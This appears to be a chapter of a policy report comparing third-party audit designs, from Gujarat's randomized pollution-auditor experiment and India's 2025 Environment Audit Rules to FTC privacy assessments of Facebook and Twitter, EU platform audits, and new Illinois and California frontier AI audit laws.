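Engineering colleges then rechecked 20% of the auditors' visits, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which visits the colleges would repeat. The colleges audited only the dirtiest tier of plants, so they did not compete with the audit firms they checked.

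If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invents the readings from ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of those visits backchecked. A single mismatch proves little, because pollution varies from day to day and half the backchecks came more than ten days after the audit. But if an auditor's readings are usually lower than the backchecks, chance is an unlikely explanation.

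In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy. In the second, they tied pay to how closely auditors' readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received INR 52,500 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the least accurate quarter INR 35,000, which kept the average at INR 45,000. US law bans contingent fees for company auditors, but Gujarat's bonus depended on matching a second measurement, so an auditor gained nothing by reporting a plant as cleaner or dirtier than it was.

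To judge the old system, the researchers also needed reliable readings from plants that had hired their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, they had the colleges take readings at a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors or giving the board the results. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### More honest audits, and somewhat less pollution

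The old system produced a lot of false data. Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney gases, while backchecks found that 59% did.

The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the backchecks. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the backchecks would have clustered there too. The auditors were more likely inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

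| | Plant hired its auditor | Auditor assigned by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some particulate readings still clustered just below the limit, which suggests that some false reports remained.

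The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) compared with plants in the old system. Most of the fall was in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the fall in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

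The overall fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had poor records and other samples from them were also high.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. This fits the way the board punished violations, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board warned a plant of closure or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

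*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders, gives preliminary results from a related trial in which the board roughly doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Plants inspected more often received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers suggest this was because penalties were still several steps away from an inspection. That was also true of an audit, so it does not fully explain why better audits seemed to work when extra inspections did not.

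### The same auditors under both systems

The firms that volunteered for the new system may have been more honest than the others, which could explain the results. The researchers could test this because nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, auditing some plants that had hired them and others assigned to them at random.

An audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it was randomly assigned than at a plant that had hired it. The gap across all firms was 15 points, so differences in honesty between firms cannot explain the result. The extra income from assigned plants cannot explain it either, because a firm could have spent that money on better work at all its plants. The auditors also knew that researchers were studying them, but that should have made them careful at every plant.

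The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare each firm's readings directly with the backchecks, which accounts for any change in actual pollution. The same firms still under-reported less at assigned plants, by 0.15 standard deviations, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the new system had no effect. This test was likely to be less precise because far fewer readings had a matching backcheck.

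These results are better evidence about deliberate leniency than about sincere bias. The low prices suggest that auditors never took many of the samples, and an auditor can't sincerely misjudge a sample that was never taken. The accountants in the opening section's experiments were judging ambiguous problems in good faith, and random assignment might not have removed their bias towards the client.

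### Why each part needs the others

The researchers had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, so they tested random assignment, central payment and backchecks as one package, to which they later added pay for accuracy. They therefore cannot say how much each part contributed, but they argue that most of the parts would have been weak alone.

Higher pay without backchecks would probably have achieved little. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about INR 26,000 more than the usual practice, while the new fee was only INR 21,000 above the old average. An auditor who kept inventing readings could have pocketed the increase or shared it with the plant. With backchecks, the higher fee gives auditors a reason to be honest, because the board could exclude a dishonest firm from well-paid work.

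If auditors are backchecked but not randomly assigned, the plant can still choose its own auditor. The board might occasionally catch a lenient auditor, but a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Paying auditors centrally without randomly assigning them has the same weakness.

Random assignment alone fails if the auditor's fee is too low to cover the measurements. It could also expose plants to extortion, since an auditor that a plant cannot replace could demand money for a good report. A fixed fee removes legitimate negotiation over the price of the audit, and backchecks make it riskier for an auditor to demand a bribe.

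The evidence on individual parts of the reform is tentative. Reported pollution at the assigned plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. But the number of firms auditing those plants also rose from 18 to 27 between the two years, so the pay may not explain the whole jump. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also seem to have become more accurate at plants that had hired them, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might visit those plants too.

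### How far the results apply

The experiment lasted two years in one state, and most of the plants made textiles. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink over time, for example if the backcheckers began colluding with the auditors. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so a manager could run the cleaning equipment only on those days. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year, although the board could in theory close them for it.

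Pollution is easier to check than a bond rating, because an engineer can return within two weeks and repeat the measurement. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better for company audits, so that auditors do not have to learn a new business every year.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so poor a comparison that the result was almost certain. The blogger also said that randomly assigned audits were already common in some Indian states for small public works such as school buildings. Duflo and colleagues had written that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so the design may have been less new than they thought.

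But Gujarat had used the old system since 1996, and gulzar05 accepts that the study helped overcome resistance within the board. A more useful comparison would have been a third group of plants that kept their choice of auditor but faced backchecks. That reform would have been easier to introduce, and nobody knows how much of the 80% reduction in false reports it could have achieved.

The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They call the figures far from definitive. The costs include the equipment plants bought to reduce pollution but not the expense of running it.

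### What Gujarat kept

The researchers recommended that the board assign auditors at random every year, fix their pay and hire outside experts for backchecks. The board's leaders approved changes in 2012, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. In January 2015 they issued a revised scheme that cited the study.

Since March 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence a match. J-PAL says plants pay a fixed fee for the audit, whereas in the experiment the money came from a central pool. This difference may not matter much if the plant has to pay in full regardless of the auditor's findings. If it can delay payment or haggle, it regains some influence over the auditor.

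J-PAL says the board adopted the tested reforms but does not mention backchecks or accuracy pay in its description of the scheme. If the board left them out, then by the researchers' own argument the scheme will work less well than the experiment did. Auditors who cannot lose the client have little reason to favour the plant, but without backchecks they also have little reason to take the samples. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since 2015.

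### The national rules of 2025

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a national profession of registered environmental auditors. These auditors can check compliance with pollution permits, forestry and wildlife approvals, and several recycling schemes. Their audits will supplement government inspections. The state boards need the help because 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant in 2025, according to the news site Mongabay India.

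The rules combine all three designs. Rule 12(1) is a categorical disqualification. An auditor may not audit a project if any of the following applies:

- The auditor is the owner's relative, employee, employer or business partner, or has another contract with the owner outside the audit.
- The auditor has, or has ever had, a financial interest in the project or a related company.
- The auditor would be checking work done by the auditor's own firm, such as the project's environmental impact assessment.
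- The auditor has accepted a gift, commission or other inducement.

The ban on financial interests covers any "reasonable likelihood or expectation of financial gain". Read literally, that would disqualify an auditor who hopes the client will rehire them, and this hope is the main conflict of interest in most audit markets. The ministry probably did not intend this reading, because the same words could cover the audit fee itself. Rule 12 sets no cooling-off period after an audit, so an auditor could take a job at the plant the following month.

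Rule 12(2) also requires the auditor to submit an undertaking in a set format before starting any task. Prosecutors and companies can negotiate a corporate monitor's promises for each case, but with thousands of plants, a standard form is quicker and easier to compare. However, it is less likely to cover an unusual conflict of interest.

Rule 13 then requires a "random assignment method" to match auditors to projects, subject to the bans in rule 12. These safeguards can make up for each other's gaps. A lottery alone might assign a plant to the consultant who designed its treatment works, but the bans should remove that consultant from the draw. The undertaking may reveal a tie that the official register does not record.

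These safeguards can also interfere with each other. A plant that wants to avoid a strict auditor could offer that auditor a small consulting contract, which would disqualify the auditor from the next draw. This would be expensive with hundreds of auditors on the list but might be practical where only a handful work nearby. Publishing how often auditors drop out of draws, and why, would make the tactic easier to spot.

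| | Experiment, 2009–10 | Gujarat since 2015 | National rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | By lot | By lot, using software | By lot, but owners may also assign audits |
| Fee | INR 45,000 on average | Fixed | Left to guidelines |
| Who pays | Central pool | The plant | Left to guidelines |
| Backchecks | 20% of visits | Not mentioned by J-PAL | No set share |
| Accuracy pay | In the second year | Not mentioned by J-PAL | None in the rules |

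### Can the owner still choose?

Rule 13 makes no exception to random assignment. But under rule 3(x), auditors may carry out audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the project's owner. Rule 12(2) also refers to tasks assigned by the owner.

The rules can be reconciled if the owner requests an audit and a lottery decides who performs it. They can also be reconciled if the lottery covers only audits ordered by the authorities, and owners can hire whomever they like for their own purposes. Mongabay India describes the second arrangement, in which industries hire auditors to check their own compliance. Rule 4 gives some support to this reading because it gives auditors a right to enter premises and take samples only when a government body has assigned the work. The national government has the final say in disputes over what the rules mean.

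The second reading would do little harm if owners used the audits only to find and fix problems. It would defeat the lottery if a regulator accepted a report from the owner's chosen auditor instead of one from an auditor drawn by lot. Even if regulators kept the two kinds of audit separate, an auditor assigned to a plant might be lenient in the hope of being hired for private audits later. The Franken amendment on credit ratings had a similar gap.

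Payment is also unsettled, because Rule 14 leaves the audit fee and how auditors receive it to future guidelines. The ministry could use them to set up a central pool like the one in the experiment, or to let plants pay auditors directly. Mongabay India notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from payment.

The rules do not require random backchecks either. The agency that runs the scheme must monitor auditors' performance, and the ministry can suspend or ban auditors who falsify data. Officials can also inspect a plant themselves. If their report conflicts with the auditor's, theirs overrides it under rule 16(2), provided they record their reasons and a senior official approves.

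That power could expose a dishonest auditor, but it could also help an official suppress an honest one's findings. The law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur argue in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, that the power reduces the auditor's report to advice. They suggest that regulators review a random subset of audits instead, which would be closer to Gujarat's backchecks. They also object that the rules do not require anyone to publish audit reports, so a plant's neighbours may never learn that an auditor and an official disagreed.

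Accurate reports will still need a regulator willing to act on them. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of Bihar's pollution board, made this point to Mongabay India. The Gujarat results support him, since only the plants most likely to face severe penalties clearly cut their pollution when the audits improved.

### The rules in 2026

The government expanded the new auditors' role before it had registered any under the scheme. In January 2026, the ministry changed its permit guidelines so that registered auditors could visit plants and verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape*. The same changes ended periodic renewals of operating permits, which now stay valid until a regulator cancels them, so regulators will depend more on inspections and audits to find violations.

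On 18 March, the ministry put the National Productivity Council, a government body, in charge of the scheme for five years. The council's tasks include setting eligibility criteria, running examinations, keeping the public register and developing the digital systems for audits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*.

The Council will therefore control the roster, and it belongs to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, whose job is to help businesses grow. An agency that decides who may audit can weaken a lottery by admitting lenient firms, though the Council's place in this ministry does not mean it will favour polluters. Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, warned before the appointment that the agency could become "pliant to industry or government pressures".

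The National Productivity Council had a slow start. While testing its website, it accidentally published draft guidelines for certifying auditors, then issued a *Corrigendum* telling everyone to disregard them. On 26 May, it announced that application forms for auditors would be "available soon", and the notice was still on its website in early June.

That month, the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said the government had made environmental audits mandatory for companies with environmental permits, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt rolls out third-party environmental audits to curb illegal mining*. But auditors apparently could not yet apply to join the scheme, so the lottery had no auditors to choose from.

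## Technology companies' outside assessors: US privacy orders and EU platform audits

In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again, but outsiders have no such simple test of how a social network handles its users' data. They depend heavily on what the company shows its assessor. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required outside assessments of Twitter since 2011 and of Facebook since 2012. The EU now requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In each case, the company chooses and pays its own assessor or auditor.

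### Facebook's 2012 order

The FTC's first case against Facebook ended in a settlement that took effect in 2012. The settlement order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years. When a member of the public urged the agency to fine the company, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no power to impose a penalty for the original violations but could seek one if Facebook broke the order.

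Facebook chose PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the Daily Herald reported that the agency's leaders and veterans saw potential conflicts of interest in it. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, said the country had been "trying to do it on the cheap".

Facebook also sent PwC's first assessment to the FTC itself. It enclosed a letter saying that the assessment reaffirmed the company's commitment to privacy, and asked the agency to keep parts of the assessment confidential (Facebook, 2013).

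### What PwC tested

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users through an outside app. Facebook found out in late 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* (2018). PwC's third regular assessment covered the two years ending on 11 February 2017, so Facebook found out less than a year into that period. PwC (2018) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" throughout that period.

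The public learned of this only after the scandal broke, when the privacy group EPIC obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request (EPIC, 2018).

PwC's 2017 opinion covered less than it seemed to. PwC's staff questioned Facebook's employees, watched procedures and inspected records, but the opinion rested on the programme as Facebook's management described it. PwC had similarly described its 2015 assessment as an examination of a statement by management, judged against "Company-specific criteria". The longer extract in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) shows that Facebook identified the risks and designed the controls. PwC tested whether the controls worked but did not examine whether Facebook was complying with privacy laws.

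Suppose a company tries to prevent misuse by requiring every app developer to accept terms that forbid selling user data. An assessor who checks 50 developers and finds that all of them accepted the terms could report that this control works, even if one of them is still selling data.

The 2012 order encouraged this kind of assessment. It required the assessor to describe the company's controls and certify that they were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance", and PwC's opinion closely follows that wording. The order did not require the assessor to look for actual misuse.

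PwC may also not have known about Cambridge Analytica. MIT Technology Review reported that nobody outside knew whether Facebook had told PwC, and 9to5Mac reported that it was unclear whether Facebook had to. PwC declined to comment, according to The Express Tribune's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018). Without a tip, an assessor is unlikely to find a rare abuse by sampling. If 10 apps out of 50,000 were misusing data, a random check of 100 apps would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

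PwC's favourable opinion is therefore only weak evidence that PwC was lenient. A strict assessor chosen at random could have reached the same conclusion with the same instructions and information. Facebook's control over the appointment may still have made PwC less inquisitive, but the published parts of the assessment do not show whether it did.

### What changed in the 2019 order

In July 2019, the government accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, partly by misrepresenting what information it made available to outsiders. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much more detailed order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new order into effect the following April, with two commissioners dissenting.

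| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Facebook | Facebook |
| Approval | FTC | FTC and a committee of independent directors |
| Removal | No specific rule | Needs a majority of the committee |
| Management's statements | PwC examined management's assertion about the programme | No finding may rely primarily on them |
| Evidence | No duty to justify its sufficiency | The assessor must list the evidence and explain why it is sufficient |
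| Meetings without management | None required | At least quarterly, with the committee |
| Who sends the report to the FTC | Facebook | Facebook, within 10 days of completion |

The order lets the FTC approve or reject the assessor for each assessment, so it can refuse a firm whose last report was poor. The Justice Department approves corporate monitors in a similar way, but Facebook, unlike companies proposing those monitors, does not have to offer several candidates. The order requires the assessor to be "qualified, objective, independent" but does not list prohibited ties. It sets no cooling-off period or limit on how long a firm may serve, and it leaves the directors' committee to evaluate the assessor's independence.

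That committee needed extra safeguards because Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, controlled a majority of shareholder votes. The order gave a separate group of independent directors sole authority to recommend who joins or leaves the committee. It also required a two-thirds shareholder vote to remove a member for good-faith privacy work, which was more than Zuckerberg controlled. The FTC said in a fact sheet that he "does not control" the committee or the assessor. That is a fair description of his personal power, but his company still finds and pays the assessor.

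The rule on management's statements addresses the main weakness of the PwC assessments. The assessor must sign a declaration that it did not rely primarily on managers' assertions, and it must look for gaps in the programme as well as test existing controls. Facebook still lists the risks its safeguards are meant to address, but the assessor can now report that the list is incomplete.

Facebook must also tell the assessor all material facts. If it confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. The assessor should therefore learn of any repeat of the Cambridge Analytica case, provided Facebook investigates promptly enough to confirm it. Facebook can still withhold documents covered by a reasonable claim of legal privilege.

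Under the order, Facebook, not the assessor, sends the completed report to the FTC. But the agency can require the assessor to hand over its supporting documents within 10 days, and the assessor may not refuse on grounds of confidentiality or privilege. The FTC could use these documents to recheck the assessor's reasoning, and might find evidence in them if Facebook had persuaded the assessor to soften a finding. A true backcheck, however, would require someone to test Facebook's systems again.

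The consulting firm Protiviti (2021) completed the first assessment under the new order. It addressed its report to Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, and copied the directors' committee. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) said the agreement had already improved almost every part of the company's approach to privacy.

The FTC was less satisfied, and in May 2023 it proposed tightening the order again, alleging that the company, by then called Meta, had repeatedly broken its privacy promises. It relied partly on gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found. Meta disputed the allegations, but the case suggests that an assessor chosen and paid by the company can produce a critical report when the order requires one. It does not prove that the new clauses led to the critical report, because the assessor was a different firm and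 knew that the FTC would read its work closely after the PwC episode.

### EY's resignation from Twitter

The FTC used a similar order for Twitter, which became X in 2023. Twitter had collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security but also used them to target advertising. In May 2022, it agreed to pay $150 million and accept new outside assessments. It hired EY that July, with the FTC's approval, and the first assessment was due by 25 July 2023.

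Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and became its only director, so the company had no independent directors who could protect the assessor. About half the staff left within weeks. Former executives testified that about half of the information security controls and 37% of the privacy controls no longer had anyone responsible for them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023).

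EY had planned to start work at Twitter in January 2023. The company said it did not have the staff to support the work, and EY's main contact changed six times in two months. In February, Twitter offered a start date of 15 March, which would have left EY about four months instead of roughly six. EY resigned on 27 February without producing a report.

The company later blamed the FTC for compromising EY's independence, citing testimony from EY partner David Roque. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) quotes this testimony at length. Roque said he had felt "as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before EY began. Agency staff had given EY a list of procedures they expected it to perform, and he believed they expected EY to find deficiencies. He called this level of outside involvement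 unusual. X asked the court to end or change its settlement and separately sought EY's documents about contacts with the agency, as Bloomberg Law's *X Seeks Access to Auditor's Contact With Privacy Regulator* (2023) reported.

The government quoted other parts of the same testimony, in which Roque said EY left because of Twitter's lack of resources, the shortage of time and the turnover of executives. EY also needed an executive to sign a letter confirming that the company had described its programme truthfully, and it was no longer sure anyone could. Roque agreed that the FTC's conversations with EY had focused on getting the information needed to judge the programme.

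According to the government, FTC staff told EY in January 2023 that they would be surprised by a report with no negative results in certain areas and would follow up to find out why. The staff already had evidence of gaps, and the order required EY to identify gaps.

These accounts are mostly consistent. Twitter's disorder better explains the resignation, since Roque gave it as the reason and did not say that EY left because of the FTC meetings. But he also had grounds for concern about the FTC. An agency that can veto an assessor's next appointment has some power over that assessor, and EY had reason to worry about the consequences of finding fewer faults than the agency expected. FTC staff could have given EY their evidence and described the tests they wanted without saying what results they expected.

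In November 2023, without deciding who was right, the court refused X's request because the duties X wanted to escape came from the FTC's own order, which the court had no power to change.

Rules against dismissing an assessor would not have prevented this outcome, because a company can drive an assessor away by failing to provide staff, documents or time, whether or not it means to. Under the Franken plan, an uncooperative bond issuer could have done the same to a rating agency. When an assessor resigns, the regulator should at least receive a report on the work the assessor could not do, and could then choose the replacement.

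X instead selected FTI Consulting, and the FTC approved it. In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), X says that FTI has completed two assessments and found no material breach of the order in the latest one. That assessment covers May 2023 to May 2025, so it does not contradict the testimony about missing staff in late 2022. However, X chose which of FTI's findings to quote and redacted some of the surrounding text.

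In its May 2026 petition, X asks the FTC to cancel the order or end it before the end of the year. X says that compliance has cost nearly $17 million, that the order duplicates other privacy laws, and that the people responsible for the original failures have left. It also argues that regulators could use the order to pressure speech. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, supported the petition in June. If the FTC grants the petition, the assessments will end more than fifteen years early.

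### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its safeguards to every very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of their compliance with these duties and others, such as handling complaints and disclosing advertisements.

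The platform hires the auditor, subject to these limits:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months.
- It must promise not to sell such services for 12 months after the audit.
- It may not audit the same platform under Article 37 for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

These rules resemble the bans on company auditors selling other services, but are looser in some ways. They cover only services related to the audit, so an accounting firm could earn €2 million from auditing a platform and €20 million from unrelated tax advice. They also have no equivalent to the EU's 70% cap on a company auditor's other fees. The ten-year limit has little effect in the early years, as with company auditors.

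The Act does not require the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, to approve the auditor beforehand. In this respect, a platform has more freedom than Facebook has under its FTC order. The platform can also replace a strict auditor after a year, as long as the new firm meets the conditions.

The Act gives the auditor stronger rights once it is hired. The platform must give it access to relevant data and premises, answer its questions, and avoid hampering or unduly influencing the audit. The auditor must give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one, and must explain any part it could not audit. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't.

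Platforms must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, although they can remove confidential material. The public can therefore learn the auditor's conclusion without a freedom of information request, which EPIC needed to learn PwC's.

The first large group of audit reports appeared in late November 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a specialist in testing AI systems. Most of these auditors were established accounting or consulting firms that sold many other services. FTI was already X's assessor under the FTC order, which gave it useful knowledge of the company but also a second source of income from it.

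The overall opinions in EU platform audits are a poor measure of how badly a platform performed. Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative. A platform with a minor fault in its advertising database can therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that fails to protect children. The conclusions on each duty are more informative, especially when the auditor explains its tests.

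Those conclusions depend on standards that the Act leaves vague. It requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, but it does not set a deadline or specify how much risk may remain. The Commission's rules require platforms to give auditors any benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. An auditor can reject a benchmark, but may find it hard to challenge without an accepted alternative. PwC's use of criteria specific to Facebook created much the same problem.

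Suppose one platform aims to answer 90% of complaints within a day and another allows a week. If each meets its own target, both could receive a positive conclusion. Readers comparing the two reports would learn little about which platform treats its users better.

### Why the assessments were weak

Narrow scope and Facebook's choice of criteria explain most of what is publicly known about the PwC assessments. PwC tested controls against those criteria, so it could approve the programme without establishing whether outside apps were misusing data. Poor access may have made this worse if Facebook did not tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica. In EY's case, access was clearly the main problem, because the company it was assessing could not support the work.

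The company's choice of assessor probably mattered too, but these cases do not isolate its effect. A proper test would give similar platforms the same standards and access, then let some choose their auditor and assign auditors to the rest. Nobody has run such a test, and even a well-run one might give an unclear answer, because there are only a few dozen very large platforms and they differ as much as Wikipedia and TikTok.

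Changing the selection method alone would therefore achieve little. An auditor drawn by lot would still have to decide what "timely" means and need the platform's staff to explain its systems. Fixed standards and guaranteed access should come first, partly because they would make lenient auditors easier to spot. If two firms applied the same test to the same records, a regulator could compare their findings.

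The EU already has part of such a check. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study the risks the Act covers. They do not repeat the auditors' work, and a request can take months. But a researcher who finds widespread harm on a platform with a clean audit would give the Commission good reason to examine the audit.

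## Frontier AI audit laws: who may audit and who chooses

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly brought in outside evaluators voluntarily. That began to change in 2026. Illinois passed a law that will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, California passed two laws on who may do such work, and a bill in Congress would have the federal government license the overseers. Under all of these measures, as with the EU's platform audits, the developer would still choose the firm that checks it.

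### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety information. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes Illinois as the first state to add a compulsory yearly audit by an independent third party.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes this duty on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, they must each publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act covers risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, where one incident could kill or seriously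 injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

The audit duty starts on the same date. The rules on conflicts of interest are short:

- The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the audit's results.
- The audit report must list the people who worked on it, describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts, and disclose any conflicts those people have.

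The first two are fixed rules of the kind that govern company auditors. The third requires only disclosure, which is weaker than an undertaking because nobody has to promise to avoid or end a conflict. The disclosure also comes in the finished report, when readers can still distrust the audit but it is too late to object to the auditor. It covers the conflicts of "personnel", so it may not cover the audit firm's own income from the developer.

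The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These limits make sense for security, since a leaked description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But without notes or copies, the auditor will find it hard to defend a critical finding, and nobody could recheck the audit from the auditor's files.

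The audit's scope may matter more than any of these rules. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework provisions, but the developer writes its own framework. If a developer sets its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge too high, an auditor can still truthfully report that the developer followed its framework. PwC was in much the same position when it tested Facebook's privacy controls against company-specific criteria.

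### What Illinois leaves open

The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, so the appointment comes up for renewal every year. The Act does not limit dismissal or require the developer to explain a change of auditor or report it to the state. It also sets no maximum term, so one firm could audit the same developer indefinitely. An auditor could therefore lose future income by reporting a fault, like the one in the opening section's invented example, who stood to lose 500.

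Consulting is harder to judge, because the Act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, and a court might decide that it also covers a large consulting contract, or that a firm with such a contract cannot perform an "independent" audit. But Illinois has no list of forbidden services like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Act lets the developer pay the auditor "for its services" without limiting those services to auditing. The ban on results-based pay covers any payment, so it would prohibit an explicit deal to award consulting work in return for a clean report, but an unspoken expectation of such work would be very hard to prove.

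There is no cooling-off period either. A lead auditor could sign the report on Friday and start work for the developer on Monday.

The state may also see less of the report than the developer does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If either office asks for access, the Act entitles it only to a redacted version. The developer makes the redactions itself. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

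Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected the state to obtain some of these reports, but they did not require anyone to hand one over. The Attorney General might get a copy through a lawsuit, though the office would usually have to suspect a problem first.

Only the Attorney General can sue a developer over a missed audit. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act has no penalty for a careless or dishonest auditor, and no list of auditors from which the state could remove one.

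### California's register of auditors

Under California's AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law. AB 1405 does not require any developer to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois will require audits but will not register auditors.

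An auditor registers by supplying its name, its certifications, a short description of its services and an account of its methods. The agency does not have to test whether the methods work, and the register must carry a notice that listing is not an endorsement. The register is closer to a directory with a complaints procedure than to the roster of rating agencies that Senator Franken wanted.

The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

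- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- A person working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in it.
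- The auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Earlier drafts had stricter employment rules. One barred an auditor from accepting employment with a client for 12 months after an audit, and a later one added a ban on auditing any client that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final version bars new jobs only while the person is working on the audit, and it applies the 12-month rule for past employment only to people who had a material role in whatever is under audit. Amendments also strengthened the bill in other ways, by adding the general standard and the ban on self-review. But the hope of a job with the client after the audit can influence an auditor even if no one negotiates over it during the audit, and the final text no longer addresses that.

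The final law does not ban consulting by name. Advice on the system under audit would usually break the self-review rule. Unrelated work, such as tax advice or staff training, would be allowed unless it was judged to impair independence, and the auditor would make that judgment first. The SEC's test of what a reasonable investor would conclude works in much the same way. Under that test, EY's conduct at Sealed Air was caught only after the company discovered it.

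The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules when they perform assurance work, provided they comply with their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must refer the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. This avoids duplicating the rules and discipline that accounting firms already have. It also means two auditors bidding for the same job could face different rules on consulting and future employment.

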